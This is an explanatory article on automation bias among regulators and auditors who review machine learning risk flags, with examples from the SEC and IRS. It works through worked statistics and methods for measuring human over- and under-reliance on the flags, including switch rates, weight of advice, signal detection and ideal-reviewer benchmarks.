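# Automation bias among expert reviewers of machine learning flags in regulation and auditing

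## How machine learning flags reach an expert reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated cue more weight than its accuracy warrants, letting it replace one's own search and judgement. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, but a version of it now affects financial regulators, tax authorities and accounting firms. These organisations receive far more filings and transactions than their staff can read, so they use a machine learning model (a program that learns patterns from past data instead of following rules someone wrote) to flag the items that seem to deserve an expert's attention. A reviewer, who is a trained official or auditor, then decides what happens to each case. Reviewers can rely too heavily on a flag or on its absence. They can also dismiss correct flags, and several studies of officials and auditors found this instead of over-reliance.

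How much leaning is too much depends on what the flag is worth, and that depends on how it came about.

### From filing to decision

Suppose an investment adviser, a firm that manages other people's money for a fee, files its disclosure document, Form ADV, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The form contains boxes, figures and prose. The SEC has too few examiners to visit every adviser every year, so it has to choose which ones to visit. According to an outline by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2025), its examinations division uses large sets of industry and firm data and filings such as Form ADV to make this choice. It sometimes also uses press coverage, tips, complaints and local staff's knowledge of a firm.

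The fullest public account of a model doing part of this work is a nine-year-old speech, *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017), given by the SEC's then acting chief economist. It describes a system with two stages. The first stage processes the filings of all advisers together, only to find unusual ones. A topic model finds words that tend to occur together, treats each cluster as a theme, and measures how much of each theme a filing contains. This shows which advisers have a different mix of themes from their peers. A separate count of financial terms with negative connotations gauges the filing's tone. This stage uses no information about what misconduct looks like, so an unusual filing may be honest.

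The SEC's staff next fed the measures of oddity and the outcomes of past examinations to a second algorithm, which learned which kinds of oddity had gone together with trouble. This algorithm gives our adviser's new filing a score that estimates risk.

A score becomes a flag only when someone sets a threshold and decides that a person will review everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real problems but also produces more false alarms. The SEC used its model to help set priorities for examinations. When examiners work from a ranked list like this, the threshold in effect depends on how many cases they have time to review.

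Expert staff then had to examine the model's output critically before anyone acted on it because, as Bauguess acknowledged, the model gave false alarms and a raised risk of misconduct often had an innocent explanation. For example, an adviser's filing may look unusual because its business is unusual. If staff sent examiners in and the examiners found something, a referral to the enforcement staff could follow, and then an enforcement action. Bauguess held that a prediction could not and should not be the sole basis for such an action, which would still need testimony or documents. Several people may therefore review the same flag, and each later reviewer sees a case that someone else has already thought worth pursuing.

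The outcome of the examination becomes training data for the next version of the model. As Bauguess put it, you do not see fraud until you find it, and the SEC can learn the truth only about advisers it chose to examine. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A kind of misconduct that examiners have never looked for may be absent from the training data, in which case the model will continue to miss it. A reviewer who wrongly upholds a flag may also cause the next model to repeat the error.

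In back-tests, which run a model over old filings whose outcomes are already on record, the model was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. Most of its flags could still be false alarms. If one filing in fifty deserved a referral, a random pick would be right 2% of the time and the model's pick 10% of the time, so nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Bauguess gave neither the underlying rate nor the number of false alarms, so the true share could be well above or below 90%.

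Less detail is available about the SEC's present practice. *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's summary of remarks Paul Atkins made in March 2026, lists the purposes of the tools that an internal task force has been promoting since August 2025, including risk assessment for examinations, detection of possible fraud, and faster review of disclosures. Atkins repeated the old rule almost word for word, saying that algorithmic detection cannot be the sole basis of an enforcement action. The trade publication FedScoop has described staff using machine learning for risk and trend analysis of company filings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the SEC also uses AI to look for insider trading, and that subject experts review the flagged trades and decide whether to investigate further.

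Szczepanik (2025), the SEC's chief AI officer, wrote in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* that staff already had access to a number of large language models while she was still drafting an agency-wide risk management framework. In the meantime, staff had guidance on particular uses. It is unclear from these sources whether the 2017 adviser model is still in use, and there seems to be no later public back-test of it.

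Anyone searching for newer documents may find the same technology under a different name. The SEC's (2024) web page on the subject, last updated in October 2026, now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It does so because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to swap the terms, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

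### How common such screening is

In this literature, a supervisor is an official or agency that oversees banks, insurers and other firms, not the reviewer's boss. Technology that helps with this work is called suptech. Most figures count suptech of every kind, so they are easy to misread as figures for machine learning alone.

The summary of *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a think tank at the World Bank, says that 85% of financial authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing ones use "AI-powered" tools. The body of the brief gives the same percentages for suptech in general, which would include a portal that collects banks' quarterly reports. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) also gives them for suptech in general and traces them to a survey by the Cambridge SupTech Lab. Central Banking's *Supervisors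 widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* found in 2025 that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions used suptech, nearly all of them for collecting and checking data, and that AI was much less widespread.

Adoption figures are lower in surveys about AI itself. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 firms, vendors and authorities. Of the 130 authorities, 48% were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. Only two in ten reported advanced adoption, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), and financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the regulators' rate. Adoption by authorities is rising, though. CGAP cites a 2025 survey in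 which 30% of 120 authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis, up from 17% a year before.

Much of the recent activity concerns generative AI, which writes text, and tools that only draft inspection reports don't produce flags. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 supervisory authorities early in 2025 and found that 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI, but only 12 had anything in use, mostly for drafting, summarising and translating. The distinction between generative tools and flagging tools is becoming less clear, though. One authority had developed an application that reads the lengthy assurance reports of payment firms and grades the firms' level of compliance, which serves as a flag by helping supervisors choose which firms to examine next.

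Some flags go to the regulated institution instead of an investigator. The GAO reported that the US credit union regulator predicts the value of each item in a credit union's quarterly report, flags items that fall outside the predicted range, and asks the credit union to check them. All the American financial regulators that used AI told the GAO that they combined its output with other information and never relied on it alone. That policy does not show how much weight a person gives the output after seeing it.

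An OECD comparison of 58 jurisdictions, as summarised by RegFollower, found that 69% of tax authorities were using AI in 2023. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) reports that they use it most for detecting fraud and evasion, and that risk assessment also accounts for a notable share of uses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) cites a 2024 survey which found that 79% of OECD members that use AI apply it to tax enforcement and compliance.

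The best-documented case is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses in the agency's internal inventory in June 2025, up from the 10 reported in August 2022. Some of the increase came from late recording, since 43 of the uses had begun before August 2022 but were added to the inventory only in 2023 or later. Of the 126 uses, 77 were still in development. Tax compliance and fraud accounted for 43 of the 126, and 18 of those were in operation. In most cases the model produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an IRS official reviews it and decides whether to open a tax audit or an investigation, much as at the SEC.

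The IRS lost many staff in 2025, and one official told the GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for ranking tax returns because it might have nobody to audit the returns the model picked. Others pointed out that fewer audits mean fewer known outcomes, and so less data for retraining the models when tax law changes.

### Ten thousand filings

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 filings, and 200 of them contain a serious problem. The model flags 500 filings, including 140 of those 200.

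| | Serious problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all filings that contain a problem, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The model's precision, the share of flagged filings that contain a problem, is 140 in 500, or 28%. Its recall, the share of filings with a problem that it flags, is 140 in 200, or 70%.

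This model is excellent by the standard of the SEC's back-test, fourteen times better than random, yet 72% of its flags are false because real problems are rare. Sound filings outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so the model produces 360 false flags even though it wrongly flags fewer than 4% of the sound filings.

A reviewer who always follows the model would uphold all 500 flags and clear everything else. She would make 360 commission errors, by acting on wrong flags, and 60 omission errors, by missing problems the model did not flag. These 420 errors are the same ones the model makes, so the agency would get the same results without her.

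A reviewer who ignores the model's flags finds fewer problems. Suppose he has time to read 500 filings properly. If he chooses them at random, he can expect to come across 10 of the 200 problems. If he spent the same hours on the flagged filings, he would have 140 problems in front of him, 130 more than in the random sample.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The reviewer who always follows the model is correct on 9,580 of 10,000 filings, or 95.8%. A reviewer who clears every filing unread is correct on 98% but finds no problems. When problems are this rare, a high percentage of correct decisions is no evidence that anyone is reviewing well, so commission and omission errors need separate counts. The two errors also do different harm, since a commission error puts an honest firm or taxpayer through an examination, while an omission error leaves clients with a dishonest adviser.

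The agency wants a reviewer to read the 500 flagged filings and separate the 140 real problems from the 360 false flags. Suppose she judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. She upholds 126 good flags and 36 false ones, and wrongly dismisses 14. Of the cases she sends forward, 78% are real, compared with 28% of those she received. Her review does not catch the 60 unflagged problems. Finding them by reading unflagged filings at random would take about 158 filings for each one, so few agencies try it on any scale, and omission errors mostly go unnoticed.

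### Automation bias and its neighbours

Over-reliance means following the aid when the reviewer would have done better not to, as with the 36 false flags just mentioned. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the aid when following it would have been better, as with the 14 good flags. Both terms describe the outcomes of decisions, not their causes. A reviewer may uphold a false flag because she deferred to it, or because she misread the filing herself and would have made the same mistake without the flag.

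Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. CGAP lists it among the risks that supervisors face and describes it as deferring to AI outputs without critically questioning them or the data behind them. This description is serviceable but leaves out accuracy, which affects how much deference a flag warrants. Deferring to a flag would do no harm if it were never wrong, but a flag that is right 28% of the time warrants only partial deference.

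Before the reviewer opens a flagged filing, the odds that it contains a problem are 28 to 72. Suppose she then finds an innocent explanation of a kind that is five times as common in sound filings as in bad ones. The odds drop to 28 to 360, or about 7%, and she should normally dismiss the flag. A colleague who vaguely feels that flags are right 80% of the time starts from odds of 80 to 20, and after reading the same explanation he still puts the chance of a problem at 44%. He took the explanation into account, but he showed automation bias by giving the flag too much weight from the start.

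The same sum shows the opposite failure. Let the reviewer find instead a worrying sign, five times as common in bad filings as in sound ones. Together with the flag it raises the chance of a problem to 66%. Someone who gives the flag no weight at all starts from the base rate of 2%, arrives at 9%, and may well close the file. (Both sums assume that the reviewer's evidence is separate from the model's. If she is troubled by the very sentence that set off the flag, she is counting one clue twice.)

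Much of the reliance on the aid is therefore justified trust, meaning reliance in proportion to the aid's record. An unflagged filing in this caseload has about a 0.6% chance of containing a serious problem. A reviewer with a heavy workload who gives it two minutes is acting sensibly, even if it later proves to be one of the 60 that do and she has made an omission error. It would be different if she had noticed that the adviser's stated assets did not match its custodian's figures and had let the mismatch go because there was no flag.

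Complacency is a failure of attention. After the aid has worked well for months, the reviewer checks less often or less carefully than the stakes require, and does not see the mismatch. Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who reads every page. The two overlap and can lead to the same omission error, so distinguishing them requires knowing what the reviewer looked at as well as counting errors.

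Algorithm aversion is one cause of under-reliance. It means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. A reviewer who has seen that 72 in every 100 flags were wrong, and has begun to dismiss them all, is under-relying on the model, but he is averse to algorithms only if he would have kept listening to a colleague whose tips were wrong just as often.

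## Testing reviewers with cases whose answers are known

An agency can judge whether a reviewer gives a flag too much weight only if it knows whether the filing contained a problem and what the reviewer would have decided without the flag. It seldom learns either from ordinary casework, but it can learn both from a test, because it chooses filings whose answers it already knows and controls which flags the reviewer sees.

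### Choosing the cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that the agency mixes into a reviewer's work. The best source is filings that examiners picked at random and examined in full, since they looked as hard at the honest firms as at the dishonest ones. Few agencies have many of these. Closed investigations are easier to find, but they have the problem of selective labels, and the sound filings among them look worse than most sound filings. Staff can also plant a defect in a sound filing. The answer is then certain, though an experienced reviewer may notice that the defect looks contrived.

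The set must include both filings that the model wrongly flags and filings with problems that it misses. A random sample of 200 unflagged filings from the example caseload of 10,000 would contain about one serious problem, so anyone studying omission errors has to add missed problems deliberately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deliberately included model errors in a study using genuine and fake hotel reviews. Their model could tell the two apart 86% of the time, but each of their 200 participants got eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified.

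Enriching the set like this means that overall accuracy in the test no longer predicts accuracy at work, and reviewers who notice the model failing half the time may discount it more than they would at work. Error rates within each kind of case carry over better, because the agency can reweight them to match its real caseload. Suppose a reviewer upholds 85% of the correct flags in a test and 45% of the wrong ones. At those rates, she would make 119 good referrals and 162 bad ones from the 140 correct and 360 wrong flags in the example caseload, so 42% of the cases she sent forward would be real. This assumes that she would treat each flag as she did in the test. That assumption is safer if the agency mixes a few seeded cases into real work, unannounced, than if it holds a test day with unfamiliar filings.

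### Before and after, or with and without

In a before-and-after test, the reviewer reads the filing without any flag and records a judgement. The tester then shows her the model's verdict, and she keeps or changes her judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this design, while four showed people the advice from the start (some did both). Only two of the 22 tested people with relevant expertise.

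Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the flag makes every change of mind visible. However, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, people may anchor on their first answer, which would make them look less reliant than they are. They add that much real work has no independent first judgement. A tax official who opens a case because a model flagged it, for example, has never judged it without the flag. Making her do so may also make her more careful, in which case the test would overstate how well she reviews cases in her ordinary work.

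The alternative is to compare judgements of filings with and without flags. The tester assigns flags at random, ideally so that half the reviewers see a given filing with a flag and half see it without, and the halves swap for the next filing. Differences between filings and between reviewers then cancel out on average. If 45% of reviewers wrongly find fault with a sound filing when it is flagged and 20% do when it isn't, the wrong flag has raised the rate of commission errors by 25 percentage points. However, this method can't identify which reviewers the flag misled, and it needs more judgements than a before-and-after test to detect an effect of the same size.

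The comparison also depends on whether "without a flag" means that the model checked the filing and found nothing or that no model was used. A reviewer who knows that the model found nothing has a reason to relax, so the tester needs both conditions to measure omission errors. If reviewers find 60% of the problems the model missed when they work unaided, but 40% when they know the model found nothing, the absence of flags has lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

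Both designs can show that a flag changed decisions, but neither alone can show that the change was too large, since a good flag should change some decisions.

### Agreement rates and accuracy

The measures are easiest to compare on one set of results. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 seeded cases before and after seeing the model's verdict of "problem" or "sound", and the model is wrong in 50 of them.

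| Model's verdict | Reviewer's first judgement | Cases | Switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Right | Right | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | | 200 | 30 | 166 |

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the model's verdict ÷ all decisions

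Here the reviewer's final answer matches the model's in 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. This figure does not measure deference, because she already agreed with the model in 130 cases, or 65%, before she knew its verdict. Even a reviewer who got every case right would agree with the model 75% of the time, because the model is right 75% of the time. A related measure, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the model's answer. Here it is 30 of 70, or 43%. Neither measure accounts for who was right, so neither can separate good reliance from bad.

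Accuracy does take account of it, and Schoeffer and colleagues show how it depends on the reviewer's overrides, meaning her final decisions against the model:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + share of correct overrides − share of wrong overrides

Our reviewer makes 28 correct overrides and 12 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 75% to 83%. This calculation doesn't require a first judgement, so it is useful when reviewers see the flag from the start. But it can mislead an agency that is trying to improve the review. If another reviewer overrode the same model in 40 cases chosen at random, about 30 overrides would be wrong and 10 right, and accuracy would drop to 65%. If training then persuaded him to make only 20 random overrides, accuracy would rise to 70%, although he had become no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

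*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real experimental data. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow advice more, with no sign that people got better at picking out the bad advice.

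### Harmful and helpful switches

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this trouble by splitting the results according to who was right at first. They define two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct first judgements kept ÷ cases where the reviewer was first right and the advice wrong

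Relative AI reliance is the rate of helpful switches. For someone running a review, the rate of harmful switches is easier to use than relative self-reliance, which is one minus that rate.

In the table, the model was wrong and the reviewer's first answer was right in 40 cases. She switched in 12 of them, so her harmful switch rate is 12/40, or 30%. Dividing by all 200 cases, which gives 6%, would be a mistake because she could not have made a harmful switch in the other 160, where either the model was right or her first answer was already wrong. The 6% also depends on how good the model is. Suppose the model made half as many errors, and she was right at first in 20 of those cases and switched in 6. The figure would fall to 3%, although she would be just as easy to mislead.

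The switch rate should be calculated only from cases in which the model is wrong and the reviewer's first answer was right, which makes the sample smaller. If a reviewer switches to the model's answer in 12 of 40 such cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 18% and 45%. A precise estimate for one reviewer requires many such cases, and the tester cannot know in advance which cases will qualify. It is more practical to pool results across a team and calculate separate rates for false flags and missed problems.

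Her helpful switch rate is 18/30, or 60%. The gap between 60% and 30% suggests that she can to some extent tell good advice from bad. In the hotel experiment there was almost no gap. Participants who saw advice without explanations made helpful switches 29.6% of the time, and their relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which means they made harmful switches 28.1% of the time. Because they switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, they were probably just reluctant to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Before any advice, the participants got 55.5% of the reviews right, not much better than guessing, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

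Both switch rates exclude cases where the first judgement and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also argues that reliance can't be inferred from such cases, because the person might have kept the same answer without the advice. Older scoring rules include these cases. The scheme that Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts someone as over-reliant if they start wrong, get wrong advice and stay wrong.

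The omission can matter a good deal. In ten of our reviewer's 34 final errors, she and the model made the same mistake. Without the model's support, she might have looked again and caught some of them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls this false confirmation and cites an experiment on recurring ear infections in which it accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Almost none of the doctors in that experiment revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it. Comparing them with doctors who got a second look but no advice could show how many would have revised it on their own, which a before-and-after test cannot do.

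### The pathology study and the weight of advice

The wrong denominator also appears in published work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown, which gave 560 aided judgements. A judgement counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

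In 38 of the 560 judgements, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, and note that it fits the 6% to 11% found in a review of other medical specialties. Like the 6% above, this rate is a share of all judgements. The harmful switch rate would be 38 divided by the number of judgements in which the AI was wrong and the expert was right at first, which the article's text doesn't give. If there were 200 such judgements, the rate would be 19%, and if there were 100, it would be 38%. Rosbach and colleagues published the participants' answers in the supplementary material, so anyone can calculate the actual rate.

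The experts made fewer helpful switches (29) than harmful ones, but their estimates were on average closer to the truth with the AI than without it. This is possible because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing 25%, or cross it after getting only slightly worse.

The 38 may also include errors that the AI did not cause. Someone who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer, and near the threshold a small change is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how often this happens. A shorter gap would have reduced this variation but increased the risk that experts remembered their first answer.

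Half the judgements had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but 19 cases in each condition is little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

Because the experts gave numbers, Rosbach and colleagues could also ask how far each had moved towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

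weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the expert moves to 50%, the weight is 1.5, and if she moves away from the advice to 10%, it is −0.5. Many researchers clip such values to 1 or 0, which hides the strongest reactions.

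Rosbach and colleagues instead divided the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between her final estimate and the AI's. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction in which she moved. The expert who moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, would score 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it. The average score in the study was 0.51. In a regression, which avoids some of these faults, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

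A weight of about 0.5 is right when advice is as accurate as one's own estimate and independent of it, but people usually give advice a weight of around 0.3. In the regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates how well the experts could tell good AI estimates from bad ones, because some of it would probably appear even if they had ignored the AI. Someone whose first estimate was badly off by chance will tend to do better on a second attempt, and so will move towards any good estimate, even one they haven't seen.

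Averaging is the wrong standard for a reviewer who estimates the chance of a rare problem. Suppose the base rate is 2%. A reviewer's own reading puts the chance of a problem at 50%, and a model working from separate evidence puts it at 60%. Both have found strong evidence, which together raises the chance to about 99%. If she combines the evidence correctly, her weight of advice is 4.9, which clipping would reduce to 1.

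### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who upholds more filings after seeing flags may have become better at recognising problems, or merely readier to say that there is one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying the limits of the senses, separates the two. A hit is a bad filing that the reviewer upholds, and a false alarm is a sound filing that she upholds. The theory supposes that each filing gives her an impression of some strength, that bad filings on average give stronger impressions, and that she upholds everything above a cut-off. Then:

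d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that bad and sound filings make on the reviewer. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off for upholding a flag. It is zero when she favors neither answer, positive when she demands strong evidence, and negative when she upholds flags readily.

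Suppose a test gives these results for filings that carry a flag and for filings that the reviewer knows the model has passed over:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85% | 45% | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Not flagged | 40% | 8% | 1.15 | 0.83 |

Her sensitivity is nearly the same in both rows, about 1.16, so the flag has not helped her read the filing any better. Her criterion has moved by 1.28, which means she accepts much weaker evidence when there is a flag. This shift could be taken for automation bias, and upholding the flag on 45% of sound filings looks bad.

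But an ideal reviewer would shift her criterion too, because a flagged filing is more likely to contain a problem. In the example caseload, the model flags 70% of bad filings and 3.7% of sound ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a problem by about 19, a figure that statisticians call its likelihood ratio. The absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.31. The ideal criterion follows from the odds and the stakes:

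ideal c = ln(β) ÷ d′

β = (chance that the filing is sound ÷ chance that it is bad) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

(The version in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds the value of each kind of correct decision to these costs.) If the costs are the same for flagged and unflagged filings, both the costs and the base rate cancel when we subtract one ideal criterion from the other. The ideal shift is then (ln 19 − ln 0.31) ÷ 1.16, or about 3.5. Our reviewer's criterion moved by 1.28, little more than a third of that. A shift in the criterion is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, and here she may be giving the flag too little weight.

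Given the real odds in the caseload, her criterion for flagged filings would suit someone who thinks a missed problem is about four times as bad as a false alarm, while her criterion for unflagged filings would suit someone who thinks it is sixty times as bad. She can't reasonably believe both. If four is the right ratio, she treats flagged filings sensibly but wastes effort on unflagged ones, and if it is sixty, she dismisses far too many flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

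Across the whole caseload, her rates would give 71.5% hits and 9.4% false alarms, a d′ of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the flags alone. By this measure, she and the model together separate good filings from bad less well than the model does alone.

The figure of 3.5 holds only if the reviewer's evidence is independent of the model's. If the two overlap, she should normally shift less. The figure also assumes that she knows the flags' record and that they perform the same way in the test. In a set like the hotel reviews, where the advice was wrong half the time by design, the model's verdict is uninformative, and a reviewer who realized this should not shift at all. The tester should tell reviewers what record to assume, or build the set so that the flags perform as they do at work. If the tester hides the flags from some reviewers for comparison, instead of telling them that the model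 found nothing, the ideal shift is about 2.5.

Too small a shift seems to be common in laboratory studies. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people looked for signals with and without a diagnostic aid. They did not rely on the aid more when it was more useful, and their performance with it was always below that of an ideal strategy. The gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest.

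Researchers can also make a mistake by sorting cases by whether the aid was correct before they calculate d′. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the highest sensitivity with correct computer marks, less with no marks, and the least with incorrect ones. Our reviewer would produce a more extreme version of this pattern, even though the flags change only her criterion and not her ability. Where the model is correct, bad filings have flags and sound ones do not, so her hit rate is 85%, her false alarm rate is 8% and her d′ is 2.44. Where it is incorrect, the flags are reversed, the rates are 40% and 45%, and her d′ is −0.13. Sorting by whether the filing had a flag, as in the table, avoids this mistake.

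d′ is hard to estimate from a small number of cases. A reviewer who catches all ten problems has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The standard correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, which turns 10/10 into 10.5/11. Even then, catching nine instead of ten lowers d′ by 0.6. The theory also assumes that reviewers' impressions of good and bad filings follow bell curves of equal width. A tester can check this only by asking reviewers for graded ratings as well as a yes or no.

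### Measuring against an ideal reviewer

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reviewers against an ideal reviewer. They object to calling every acceptance of wrong AI advice over-reliance, because this leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow its advice too little. Yet researchers who count the errors in such experiments often find that most came from following wrong advice, and conclude that people follow it too much.

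Their remedy begins with the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up on the AI's side. (It is the same as the switch fraction in a yes-or-no task.) A person over-relies if this share is higher than an ideal decision-maker's would be, and under-relies if it is lower. This is a statement about her average, unlike the usual meaning of over-reliance as a wrong decision to follow the aid in a particular case. The rest of the method compares scores:

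- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first judgement, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both judgements, and picks the one more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get at the real person's reliance level.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that the person and the AI could gain by working together. Guo and colleagues express two losses as shares of it:

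reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the earlier example of 200 cases, the reviewer was right in 160 at first and the model in 150, so the baseline is 160. Suppose the 70 disagreements fall into two kinds that anyone can tell apart. In 35 filings from familiar businesses, she was right 30 times and the model 5 times. In 35 from unfamiliar businesses, she was right 10 times and the model 25 times. An ideal reviewer would trust herself on the familiar filings and the model on the unfamiliar ones. She would be right in 55 of the disagreements, which would bring her total to 175 of the 200 cases.

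Our reviewer got 166 cases right, gaining 6 of the 15 extra cases available. She sided with the model in 43% of the disagreements, where the ideal is 50%, so by Guo and colleagues' definition she under-relies on it, despite her 12 harmful switches. An ideal reviewer who could side with the model only 30 times would do so all 30 times on unfamiliar filings and get about 173 cases right. Reliance loss therefore accounts for about 2 of the 15 cases (14%), and discrimination loss for about 7 (46%). She needs to learn which filings the model is good at. Telling her to trust it more would do little good, and telling her to trust it less would do harm.

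Even the ideal reviewer has a harmful switch rate of 25% here, because she abandons 10 correct first judgements by following the model on every unfamiliar filing. Our reviewer's 30% therefore looks much less damning than it would if the ideal rate were zero.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the method to a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat more than an ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

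The method requires a first judgement for every case, with all the drawbacks of asking for one, and a score that reflects how serious each error is. The benchmark is also hard to estimate. If every filing is unique, a computer that looks for the best response to each one will pick whichever judgement turned out to be right. In the example, that would raise the benchmark from 175 to 190, which no real reviewer could reach. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best response to each group, and check on held-back data that the groups are not too fine. The sorting into familiar and unfamiliar businesses is a crude version of this, and another way of sorting would give different losses.

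The tester can estimate the baseline and benchmark from a pilot before testing a whole team. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the people, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together.

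## Measuring reliance in the live caseload

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle filings that the agency chose for them. To measure how much reviewers rely on flags in ordinary work, the agency has to study its live caseload. Its records usually contain the flag, the reviewer's decision and, for some cases, the result of an investigation.

### Why case records mislead

The uphold rate, the share of flags that a reviewer sends forward, is the easiest figure to calculate, but it is hard to interpret. If it is 90%, the model may be accurate enough that nine flags in ten deserve an examination. Or the flags may be right only 28% of the time, as in the example caseload, and the reviewer may be sending them forward with little scrutiny. A low rate could come from poor flags, a dismissive reviewer or a shortage of examiners.

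Examiners learn whether a flag was correct only when they investigate the case. Suppose a reviewer upholds 200 of 500 flags and examiners confirm 110 of those 200. She made 90 commission errors, but if nobody investigates the 300 flags she dismissed, the number of real problems among them is unknown. The model's precision could be anywhere from 22%, if all her dismissals were right, to 82%, if they were all wrong and she dismissed nearly three-quarters of the real problems.

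This is the problem of selective labels, which *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes in medical testing, child welfare and financial auditing. In *Who's bogus?* (2018), a study of value added tax returns in Delhi, the model's training data had to include firms that inspectors had not caught, which could be either shell companies or legitimate businesses.

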